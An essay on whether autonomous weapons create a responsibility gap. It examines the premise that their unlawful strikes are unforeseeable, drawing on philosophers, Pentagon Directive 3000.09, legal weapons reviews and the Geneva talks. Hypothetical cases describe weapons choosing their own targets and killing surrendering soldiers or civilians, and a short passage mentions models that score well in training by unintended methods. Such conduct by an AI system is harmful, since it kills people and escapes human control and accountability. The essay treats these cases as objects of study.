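# Unpredictable Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap

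## The responsibility gap argument and the premise of unpredictability

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person fairly bears responsibility for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons that pick their own targets. Philosophers and lawyers have since debated whether such weapons create responsibility gaps. Much of the argument rests on the premise that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, nobody could have foreseen that it would.

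### What an autonomous weapon is, and how it can act unlawfully

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, both define it in nearly these words. The deployer, a commander or an operator, decides to use the weapon in a particular place and at a particular time. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The deployer therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. This point is central to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

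Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. This does not require machine learning, because a weapon can recognise a radar by a pre-programmed radio-frequency signature. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) found that existing weapons with autonomous targeting generally used simple rules of this kind.

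The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. A war crime ordinarily requires a person with guilty intent, which a drone lacks, so an "unlawful act" by a machine has to be defined differently. It means that the weapon selects and strikes a target that a soldier could not knowingly have chosen without committing a war crime. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, and he stipulates that this was not a targeting error. If a missile aimed at a tank instead hits a farmhouse because a fin broke, that is a mere error. The harm may be just as great, but nothing selected the farmhouse as a target, and armies have long experience of investigating whether someone neglected maintenance.

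This distinction is less clear in real software. If an image classifier mistakes a man waving a shirt for a man raising a rifle, the weapon has in one sense made an error, but it has still selected him as its target. Realistic cases are probably like this.

### The argument in steps

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), finds that most legal systems follow a rule of thumb when assigning blame for what an ordinary machine does. The developers are at fault if the machine departs from their specification, and the user is at fault if it works as specified but is used unlawfully.

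Plenty of cases involving autonomous weapons stay easy under this rule. An engineer who programs a weapon to hunt civilians is guilty, and so is an operator who sends one out to do it. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns what Oimann calls hard cases, in which the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. It goes like this:

1. An autonomous weapon commits an unlawful act, though nobody intended it and nobody was careless in building, testing or deploying the weapon.
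2. A person can fairly bear blame for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it.
3. Neither the programmers nor the deployer could have foreseen the act, because the weapon's behaviour depended on what it had learned and on what it met after activation. *This is the premise of unpredictability.*
4. So neither the programmers nor the deployer can fairly bear blame for the act.
5. The weapon cannot bear blame either, because it is not a moral agent and punishment would mean nothing to it.
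6. No better candidate remains, so there is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow then argues that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, and that it is therefore wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths they cause. One can accept all six steps and still reject this further argument.

The premise is somewhat hard to reconcile with step 1. Together they require a deployer who took all due care but still deployed a weapon whose conduct was unforeseeable. Anyone who thinks it careless to deploy such a weapon will reply that no such deployer exists.

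However, refuting the premise of unpredictability would not by itself close the responsibility gap. Proponents usually claim that people can neither predict nor control what the weapon does, and a lack of control might excuse even a deployer who foresaw the outcome, much as a mother may foresee her grown son's next theft without being to blame for it.

The conclusion is also stronger than it may sound, because if there is a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter that denies that AI must create responsibility gaps, distinguishes them from two ordinary difficulties. In the first, someone deserves the blame but can't be found, as when a pedestrian steps in chewing gum and the person who dropped it is long gone. In the second, the blame is hard to divide among many people. When the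 ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

### Why foresight matters to blame

Blame is a judgement of how someone acted, given what they knew or should have known. The same chapter describes a scientist who is carrying a tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks, and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but she is not to blame for them as a poisoner would be, partly because she had no reason to expect the fly. Suppose instead that the laboratory swarms with flies, that people stumble there every week, and that she carries the tube through anyway. She still could not have predicted which fly would make her stumble or on which day, but she could no longer be excused on the ground that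 she had no reason to expect an accident.

Philosophers call this requirement the epistemic condition on responsibility. As Oimann states the ordinary view, it is fitting to hold someone responsible only if the person can foresee that a device will, or is likely to, create a certain kind of outcome. A commander who neglected to find out can still meet this condition, because what he ought to have known counts too. More importantly, the condition concerns the kind of outcome. No deployer knows that a drone will kill four particular men at a bridge, but a deployer may know very well that drones like it sometimes kill men who are trying to surrender. The premise of unpredictability is nearly trivial if blame requires knowledge of the particular killing, but much harder to defend if knowledge of the general danger is enough.

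### Unpredictable, unreliable, opaque, uncontrolled

Writers on autonomous weapons often conflate four complaints, any one of which can be true of a weapon when the others are not.

A weapon is unpredictable if people cannot tell in advance what it will do in a particular situation, and unreliable if it fails often. The ICRC's 2019 report draws a similar distinction. An automatic gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles is unpredictable in that its crew cannot know what it will fire at next, or when. But it may rarely fail, its firing rule is simple enough to understand, and an operator stands by to stop it. A laser-guided bomb that loses its target whenever there is smoke is very unreliable over a burning city, where it will miss most of the time. But its crew knows when and why it will miss, and steers it with the laser all the way down.

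Many machine-learning systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell from a model's internals why it gives the output it gives. A weapon might use a neural network to recognise one class of warship on the open sea, and its engineers might be unable to explain why a given image counts as a match. The weapon would be opaque, but after thousands of trials in the same waters the engineers could still predict what it would do. It could also be almost always right, and an officer could call off the strike.

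The ICRC report similarly distinguishes knowing the process by which a system works from knowing its outcome. The process of the ship's gun is known but its outcome is not, and the reverse is true of the warship recogniser. Blame for a death depends mostly on the outcome.

In one sense, a weapon is uncontrolled if nobody can redirect or stop it after activation. A ballistic missile in flight is uncontrolled in this sense, even though it is well understood and reliably lands near where its crew aims it. Sparrow has a richer sense of control in mind, in which the deployer's orders determine whom the weapon attacks, and the missile crew never loses that kind of control.

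These distinctions matter because evidence for one complaint is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Showing that nobody can explain a network's outputs establishes that the network is opaque, but not that nobody can forecast its outputs. A statement published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, combines these ideas. In it, UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Since everybody can expect an inevitable failure, the most sensible reading is that nobody can foresee the form it will take.

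### Single acts, error rates, and weapons that keep learning

That reading depends on distinguishing two kinds of prediction. Act-level prediction is knowing what the weapon will do in one engagement, while rate-level prediction is knowing how often it will err over many engagements under stated conditions. A drug company cannot tell which patient will hallucinate on the antimalarial mefloquine, but it can learn from large numbers of patients how common the reaction is. Simpson and Müller (2015) use this case in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* to argue that, for some technologies, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its standard, and only the total number of failures does.

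The phrase "under stated conditions" matters because, according to *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, it makes little sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable in general, rather than for a given task in the hands of a given user. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the diplomats discussing a ban, likewise treats predictability as a matter of degree, meaning the likelihood that a weapon will behave as its users anticipate, within the limits of the task its designers had in mind. An error rate therefore applies to tested conditions, that is, the range of places, targets, weather and enemy behaviour in which somebody has measured the weapon's performance, and may be a poor guide elsewhere.

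It also matters whether the weapon in the field is still the one that testers saw. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Weapons that use AI for targeting have begun to appear. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters no longer change once it is in the field. Its successes and mistakes may be hard to explain, but the model that produces them does not change.

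An adaptive weapon keeps learning from experience and changing its behaviour after deployment. Wallach told the diplomats that retesting a constantly learning system is impossible, since each new task or strategy it learns can alter how it performs. A rate that testers measured may therefore no longer be accurate a few months later.

Much of the philosophical literature assumes that the weapon is adaptive. In Oimann's summary, proponents of the responsibility gap argue that the machine's behaviour is not fixed in production, because it keeps changing with the data the machine takes in during operation. The premise of unpredictability seems most natural for such weapons. If the model is frozen, defenders of the premise need another reason, most obviously that the battlefield will differ from the training data in ways nobody anticipated.

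### Where the premise sits in the wider debate

Oimann sorts the literature by whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. Whether a writer thinks the gaps exist depends a good deal on whether they compare the weapon to a tool, whose decisions are human decisions carried out after a delay, or to a soldier with some discretion. Oimann complains that many who deny the gap only point to other responsible people, such as engineers, when the worry is about individual users' moral responsibility for what the weapon did.

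On whether the problem is new, she cites Patrick Taylor Smith, who accepts that autonomous weapons are unpredictable but argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor could have anticipated. Others, including Simpson and Müller, treat some of the deaths these weapons cause as accidents, like the collapse of a sound bridge in a flood so rare that designing for it would have been wasteful.

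Proposals for closing the gap include tracing every link in the software's chain of decisions, compulsory compensation, and holding the machine itself responsible. Oimann finds all of these inadequate. Compensation, for example, pays the bereaved without giving them anyone to blame. She also doubts that command responsibility, the doctrine under which superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, can be extended to weapons, largely because of the premise of unpredictability. She argues that predicting the weapon's behaviour is not feasible in practice, so it would be very hard to establish what the commander should have known.

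On the premise, three positions compete:

- Learned and adaptive weapons are too unpredictable for any deployer to foresee their unlawful acts, so blaming the deployer would be unfair.
- The rules for fielding weapons already demand predictable ones, so whoever fields a weapon with unforeseeable effects has broken a rule and can answer for that.
- A deployer who knows that the weapon will sometimes kill unlawfully has all the foresight that blame requires, even without knowing when or whom.

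## The case that nobody can foresee what a learning weapon will do

The argument began with civilian machines. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias traces the usual rule for dividing blame between maker and user to the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. An operating manual gives the user that control by describing how the machine will react. A machine that changes its own rules as it runs soon stops matching any manual.

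One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own parameters since installation. Better engineering would not have removed the problem, because the system uses reinforcement learning. It tries things out and adjusts itself according to the results, so it cannot improve without making mistakes. Like Wallach, Matthias thinks that tests cannot keep up with a machine that is still learning.

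Matthias barely mentions weapons, but he anticipates an objection that matters a great deal for them, namely that people can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. He dismisses it in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. This dismissal is too quick, because drivers have no guarantee against accidents either, and they are sometimes to blame for them.

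He also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose illness automatically. If that is right, telling people not to switch on machines they cannot predict is pointless. It is much less clear that an army needs learning weapons.

### Sparrow on the programmers

Sparrow was concerned with future weapons far more advanced than any that existed in 2007. He thought the cruise missiles and torpedoes of the day raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The future machines would pick targets for reasons of their own, based on internal states that function like beliefs and desires and change with experience. They would not behave randomly, but he expected their actions to "quickly become somewhat unpredictable", and he thought this was enough to raise difficult ethical questions.

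He accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they were not, he sees two ways they might escape blame. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Or the weapon may have learned so much from its surroundings that its choices reflect its experience more than its original programming. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to blame the programmers for outcomes they "could neither control nor predict", just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

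The remark about warnings is a problem for anyone who thinks blame requires foreseeing the particular killing. A manufacturer who warns that the weapon may attack wrong targets has foreseen such attacks, at least as a kind of error, and so has a commander who reads the warning. Sparrow thinks this is enough to shift responsibility to the commander, so he needs a further reason to conclude that the commander is not responsible either.

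### Sparrow on the commander

Unpredictability alone may not remove an officer's responsibility for the people a weapon kills. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that it was occasionally unpredictable, using it might be close enough to firing long-range artillery. Gunners know that shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who orders them to fire is responsible for whoever the shells kill. Other writers have since based full replies to Sparrow on this comparison.

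Sparrow then argues that autonomy must be more than unpredictability. His reasoning is roughly that if autonomy were only a limit on prediction, users could trust a weapon less to attack what they wanted as it became more autonomous. But people normally think of smart weapons as more reliable than dumb ones, and some hope that future ones will tell civilian from military targets. So the autonomy of these weapons "cannot be captured by the mere fact that they are unpredictable". In his view, they are distinctive because they make choices. The commander's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it, and he thinks that once machines are really choosing their own targets, it is unfair to blame the commander for the deaths. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the weapon *could* attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious, since explaining it would require him to settle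 what free will is.

The case of the surrendering soldiers fits this argument closely. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft bombed them with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or wanted to avenge other robots. The comparison with artillery no longer works here, because a stray shell misses its target, whereas the aircraft hit the target it had selected.

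Sparrow makes a similar point about child soldiers, who cannot fully answer for what they do in war yet make decisions that their commanders do not control. He says the difficulty does not depend on children being unreliable or unpredictable. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child might still do something else. He thinks this possibility comes with being able to choose at all.

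### How much of Sparrow's argument rests on the premise

On this reading, unpredictability goes perhaps halfway toward clearing the programmers of responsibility and does very little to clear the commander. Sparrow later said something close to this in *Robots and Respect*, which makes uncertainty part of the definition of an autonomous weapon: there must be some doubt about whom it will attack and why, even when it is functioning perfectly. He wanted the definition to exclude simple automatic systems such as the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles. But he also suspected that his earlier argument about responsibility relied on a richer notion of autonomy than this one. He thought that at least some of the autonomous weapons then in early development probably had no agency at all and arguably just transmitted the intentions of the people who used them. So a weapon can be unpredictable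 enough to meet his definition without creating a responsibility gap.

However, I think the argument depends on the premise more than he lets on.

A commander who knows that a model of autonomous aircraft has bombed surrendering soldiers on five of its last six missions is obviously to blame if he sends it out and it does so again, even though his orders do not determine what it will do. The same goes for an officer who puts a boy in charge of prisoners knowing that he shoots them. A mother who foresees her grown son's next theft is in a different position, because she did not send him to the shop. Lack of control therefore seems to excuse a deployer only if he also had no good reason to expect the atrocity, so this excuse still depends on the weapon being unpredictable.

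Sparrow comes close to accepting this in a note on weapons of mass destruction. He suggests that people blame whoever uses such a weapon for all the deaths partly because it is reasonable to expect the user to know that civilians are likely to die. He adds that this may not be true of autonomous weapons, but says little about why.

His main example is also more foreseeable than it looks. In another note he says an autonomous weapon could plausibly have objectives such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. Killing prisoners could serve both. A designer who chose those objectives without a firm rule protecting prisoners would have good reason to expect a massacre eventually.

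### Versions that rest on prediction

Sparrow based his argument on the machine's ability to choose, but many later writers base theirs on people's inability to predict what the machine will do. Porter's (2021) doctoral thesis, for example, focuses on moral responsibility for the unforeseen harms that autonomous systems cause. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the ethical problem with military AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough, rather than that machines lack responsibility. This version of the argument is easier to apply to real weapons, because it doesn't need a machine with anything like beliefs, but it is also easier to refute with evidence.

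The most detailed legal version of this case is a series of posts for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, Scherer (2016) gives two reasons why neither designers nor commanders can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. Programmers cannot anticipate the nearly infinite variety of circumstances on a battlefield, and a learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it experiences after it leaves its makers. He suggests that this experience could count as a superseding cause, which in American law is an intervening event that relieves the person who set things in motion of liability. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not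 do what they could to stop it. Scherer thinks this will be hard to prove when the subordinate is a machine.

*Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) uses a story to show why a learning weapon's actions are hard to foresee. An autonomous weapon that has fought in cities in the Caucasus goes to Sana'a, Yemen, where a lieutenant who has lost several men to snipers orders it to strike any sniper nest it detects. It fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house and kills ten civilians, because houses with similar features had often hidden snipers in the Caucasus. Soldiers who knew the area would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor sniper position at the hours when patrols passed.

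A soldier who has learned to use one M777 howitzer can use any other. With a learning weapon, he would need what Scherer calls type training, which covers how the model works and how it learns, and unit familiarity, which is knowledge of what this particular weapon has learned in earlier fighting. Unit familiarity may be impossible to gain, because the weapon collects so much data that nobody may be able to tell which parts will matter in the next battle. So the officers cannot foresee that this unit will treat this sort of house as a sniper nest. The case is persuasive partly because all of them had used the model before without incident, and this unit had a clean record.

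The story is much less persuasive if the model is frozen. Every copy then behaves alike, so unit familiarity adds nothing, and a mistake about houses would tend to show up in other units' records too. Scherer is also inconsistent about what a commander must know. He first writes that the officer must have known, or should have known, that the *specific* violation would occur, but then says that the officer must have had information showing at least a significant risk of that *type* of violation. The officers in Sana'a had neither kind of knowledge. But a commander who had read that the weapon mistakes one house in two hundred for a sniper nest would have the second kind but not the first.

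Scherer's *Who's to Blame (Part 3)* (2016) lists clues, such as a well-kept children's bicycle or the smell of cooking, from which a human soldier would infer that civilians are nearby but which a weapon might miss. Anyone who can write that list has enough general knowledge to foresee the sort of mistake a weapon will make in a city. Scherer also doesn't think the responsibility gap is permanent. In *Who's to Blame (Part 6)* (2016), he suggests requiring continuous human monitoring and presuming that the monitoring commander was negligent if the weapon does something illegal. This would give commanders a strong reason to be careful, but Sparrow would still ask whether the commander deserved the punishment.

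Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, makes a narrower claim. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he accepts that engineers can analyse and test a learned function to determine how it will behave, as they do with other products. But designers and users cannot foresee the behaviour of a system that keeps modifying itself after deployment, because that behaviour depends on new data that they can neither predict nor control. He does not think that this alone rules out liability, since the law could hold the people who introduced the unpredictability liable. The difficulty arises because the machine also acts on its own without being a legal agent, which leaves no obvious user to sue or prosecute.

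He considers treating such machines like tigers, whose keepers are liable for any damage because everybody expects tigers to hurt people. One of his objections is that the person liable may not know how far the machine can change itself once it is active. He thinks justice requires that people who will be liable can understand the risks they take on and have some way to manage them.

Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, quotes Asaro making a broader claim at a conference, that these systems become more unpredictable as they become more sophisticated, so commanders feel less responsible for what they do. The point about commanders is psychological, and feeling less responsible doesn't make them less responsible. The claim that sophistication makes weapons less predictable seems to conflict with Sparrow's remark that people expect smart weapons to be more reliable.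 Both could be right if a better weapon makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to predict.

The political scientist Heather Roff gives a reason for unpredictability that does not depend on learning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), an interview with her and Asaro, she points out that the more time and distance there is between the decision to field a weapon and the strike, the more the situation on the ground can change. The commander can then say that he did not know what would happen. Asaro mentions a US test in the 1980s in which a Harpoon anti-ship missile locked on to a merchant vessel, with fatal results. This did not require the missile to learn anything. But every commander knows about the danger Roff describes, and can usually reduce it by giving the weapon less time and less space.

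Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so a weapon can be unpredictable in this sense without doing anything unlawful. The warship's automatic gun is an example.

Learning in use is only one reason a weapon's behavior is hard to foresee. A model may score well in training by a method its designers did not intend, and this may become apparent only in situations they did not think of. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier confidently mislabel it, and there are far too many possible changes to test them all. A system's behavior also depends on where it is used. Holland Michel, the UNIDIR researcher, gives the example of a drone that maps a network of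 tunnels. The drone may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but the people who launch it do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot know exactly what it will do there. An enemy may also try to confuse a weapon, and its operator may only partly understand it. These factors interact, and nobody could work through every combination in practice.

This is the broadest form of the position. It applies to frozen models as well as adaptive ones, and it would excuse both designers and deployers unless they had agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever happened. Its weakness is that it tends to treat people as blameless unless they could foresee everything the system might do. No officer can foresee everything that a platoon or a truck with worn brakes might do, so by that standard hardly anybody would be to blame for anything. A more defensible version is that deployers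 sometimes cannot tell even what kinds of unlawful strike to expect, or whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

### What would have to be true of real weapons

Sparrow's argument about choice needs a weapon that chooses in some deep sense, which would be hard to show of anything now in service. The versions that rest on prediction need less than that, but they still need quite a lot. For a deployer to be blameless because he could not have foreseen an unlawful strike, all of the following would have to hold:

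- The weapon had changed since its makers tested it, or it met conditions that the tests did not cover. Otherwise the test results are a fair guide to how often it goes wrong, provided that there were enough tests.
- The deployer could not have found this out. Scherer's officers are in this position, but they would not be if engineers had retested the weapon between missions, or if someone had compared Sana'a with the places where it had worked.
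- Nobody had reason to expect a strike of this kind. It is not enough that the time, the place and the victims came as a surprise.
- Nobody knew the overall risk, or the best available evidence put it far too low.
- It was reasonable to use a weapon about which people knew so little. Matthias gets this condition cheaply, by assuming that society cannot do without learning machines. For a weapon, someone would have to show that a careful commander would still have chosen it over a more predictable weapon, a human crew, or no attack at all.

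## The case that fielding rules already require predictable weapons

Defenders of the existing rules reply that using a weapon people know so little about is never reasonable, because the law already forbids it. On this view, no military may lawfully field the weapon that Matthias and Scherer describe.

### Legal weapons review

The legal argument begins with the rules protecting civilians in Additional Protocol I, which governments adopted in 1977. The Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood explains that if a weapon is unpredictable enough, it is hard to see how anyone could direct it at a military objective. So a very unpredictable weapon would be unlawful even if no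 government had written a rule about AI.

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to conduct a legal weapons review, which determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Reviewers might approve a warship-recognition model for use on the open sea but refuse it for use near a fishing port. They cannot make that judgement without knowing how the model behaves in both places, so a serious legal review of an autonomous weapon depends on test results.

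The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews as a matter of its own policy.

### What the Pentagon requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. A 2026 order calls for revising it, but the 2023 text shows in some detail how a military can try to keep unpredictable weapons out of service.

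Testers must examine the hardware and software under realistic conditions until they have "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. It must function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", so trials against targets that do not try to hide or deceive are not enough. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour is behaviour nobody specified that arises from training or from several systems interacting.

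The directive also limits what a weapon can encounter after activation by requiring it to complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive therefore requires the obvious remedy for the danger Roff describes, which is to give the weapon less time and less space.

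An autonomous weapon also generally needs approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before fielding, the officials must verify that lawyers have completed a legal review, that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability against an enemy who resists, and that commanders and operators are trained to understand its limits. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement when the military need is urgent.

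After the first round of operational testing, the Pentagon continues to collect data on the weapon, and any further change to it must undergo appropriate testing. The officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those they approved. The Pentagon must also monitor changes in the data the weapon takes in.

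The directive does not mention machine learning, but its rule on further changes is broad enough to cover a model that engineers have retrained, and arguably one that has retrained itself. On that reading, an adaptive weapon would need new tests whenever it learned something that affected its targeting. If Wallach is right that such retesting is impossible, the Pentagon's own rules bar it from fielding adaptive weapons, the kind for which the premise of unpredictability is most natural.

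In Scherer's story about the house in Sana'a, both the weapon's software and its operating environment had changed, so under these rules testers should have examined it again before the lieutenant received it. Even if the lieutenant is blameless, whoever sent the weapon to Yemen without new tests bears some blame.

### The dilemma

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people whom no soldier could lawfully have targeted. If it had passed honest and competent tests, and the deployer used it in conditions those tests covered, then the people responsible for it knew how it behaved in such conditions, including roughly how it goes wrong, so the premise that it is unpredictable is false. If it had failed its tests or was never tested, or the deployer sent it somewhere the tests did not cover, then somebody chose to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody had established, and that person is to blame.

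The argument for a responsibility gap depends on a harm that no one could have foreseen and that did not result from carelessness. The dilemma is meant to prove that no weapon can cause such a harm.

Wood illustrates the second kind of case with an anti-radiation missile, which generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its path and destroys it. The missile cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one, so if it is fired into an area that contains both, it will sometimes hit the civilian one. Wood argues that the missile "predictably misbehaves" and so is not unreliable. He places the fault with the people who negligently fired it where its limitations made it unsuitable.

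The example is clear partly because the missile's rule fits in one sentence, which any crew can learn. Nobody can state a neural network's rule that briefly, so a crew using one would need a record of the conditions in which it fails. The crew can be negligent in ignoring that record only if somebody has compiled it.

In Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the military ethicist Jai Galliott argues that designers have no better excuse than crews. A weapon's designer is not absolved when it somehow runs out of control, he argues, because designers know that such events are at least theoretically possible. He thinks that writers like Sparrow use thought experiments to manufacture a problem and overlook how much human work goes into even the most autonomous systems.

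John Forge, a philosopher who opposes all weapons research, is more lenient about particular deaths. He holds a designer responsible for a killing only if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in that conflict. On this view, Paul Mauser is not responsible for the massacres that German units committed in the Soviet Union with a carbine he designed in 1898. But Forge still concludes that no one should design weapons, because designers cannot know all the ways in which others will use them.

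Galliott's standard seems too easy to meet. Any car could in theory crash because of a defect, but that possibility does not make its designer to blame for the crash. Galliott himself says that societies respond to road deaths by regulating cars and drivers. Blame depends on whether the designer took the precautions that the risk called for, and judging that requires some knowledge of how likely the failure was and how much testing could have revealed about it.

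### What commanders want

Commanders also have selfish reasons to avoid a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate. It may attack their own troops, miss a target the plan depends on, or give away their position. At a 2024 conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, the researcher Kate Conroy said that "no organisation wants uncontrollable autonomous systems that they do not understand". Her remarks, published as Conroy (2024), *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add that responsible militaries already have mechanisms for complying with the laws of war, and that these, above all legal weapons reviews, are comparatively easy to reinforce. She attributes a machine's bad decisions to the people who developed, tested and limited it badly.

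This is decent evidence that armies will not deliberately buy erratic weapons, but weaker evidence that they will avoid the errors that matter most for the responsibility gap. An army will soon withdraw a weapon that sometimes fires on its own side, but a weapon that sometimes kills men who are trying to surrender does the army much less harm, and the army may never learn of those deaths. A commander who is losing may also accept a lot of unpredictability to gain speed or numbers. Conroy notes that forces in Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar have adapted commercial drones that use AI, and she expects poorer armies and armed groups to have less control over the technology they depend on.

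She also doubts that predictability is the right focus. How much predictability is enough depends on who decides and what they want to achieve, and she thinks some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current wars came from AI that did exactly what its users asked. Those cases have no responsibility gap, since the users planned the harm.

### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands

Wood's main contention is that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and a given user, which affects what passing a test can mean. His simplest example is a rifle. Even if reliability just means not jamming, testers can't give the rifle a single score, because it will jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, and more often still in a sandy desert. A marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech will get better results there than a novice.

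Autonomous weapons have similar weaknesses. Glare from snow can hinder optical sensors, and thick foliage can mask the heat of a target. A highly reliable system may become unreliable when a sandstorm arrives.

Predictability also depends on the user. An owner may easily predict the behavior of a dog that a stranger couldn't predict at all, and an engineer can often say precisely what a complex machine will do when a layperson can only guess. Wood adds that combat assault dogs can be highly reliable even though nobody can inspect their reasoning, provided their handlers stay aware that the dogs might do something unexpected.

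This strengthens the dilemma in one way. If a weapon passes only for certain tasks, places and users, a deployer can learn from its test record where he may use it, and he is negligent if he ignores that record. In line with this, the Pentagon's directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, its testing and the training of its operators, and requires the armed services to certify that training.

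But Wood also stresses that reliability depends on the skill of crews, the quality of maintenance and how quickly people counter enemy jamming, none of which a laboratory can settle in advance. A weapon may therefore pass every test and still behave unexpectedly when a tired crew uses it in unusual weather. If its engineers can predict what it will do but the lieutenant who launches it can't, he has an excuse, though his superiors may be to blame for giving him a weapon he did not understand.

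### Can programmers foresee enough?

Swoboda (2017) gives a different reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argues that programmers still control when and how a weapon learns from experience and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which he thinks is enough to hold them responsible.

The phrase most naturally refers to the overall pattern of what a system does, rather than its choice in a particular situation. The programmers of a strong chess computer cannot predict its move in a given position, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. But they can confidently predict that it will beat almost any human player.

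The first half of Swoboda's argument is a good answer to Matthias and to much of the literature that followed him. Engineers decide whether a weapon learns in the field. They can freeze the model before release, or let the weapon collect data and retrain the model at a base where testers can examine the result. An engineer who recklessly leaves learning switched on can be blamed for that choice, even if the engineer could not foresee what the weapon would learn.

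The second half depends on which pattern the programmer can predict. Someone who knows that a chess program will win still doesn't know whether it will sacrifice its queen. Likewise, a programmer may be sure that a weapon will destroy an enemy battalion without knowing how it will treat soldiers who surrender. To foresee a pattern of unlawful killing, the programmer would need to have looked for it specifically, for example by testing how the weapon responds to people surrendering in many different ways.

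Swoboda's claim is also about programmers, so it does not show that the deployer could foresee anything. If it closes the responsibility gap, it does so by placing the blame on programmers instead of the deployer.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts there has been drafting rules that treat predictability much as the defenders of existing law do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances.

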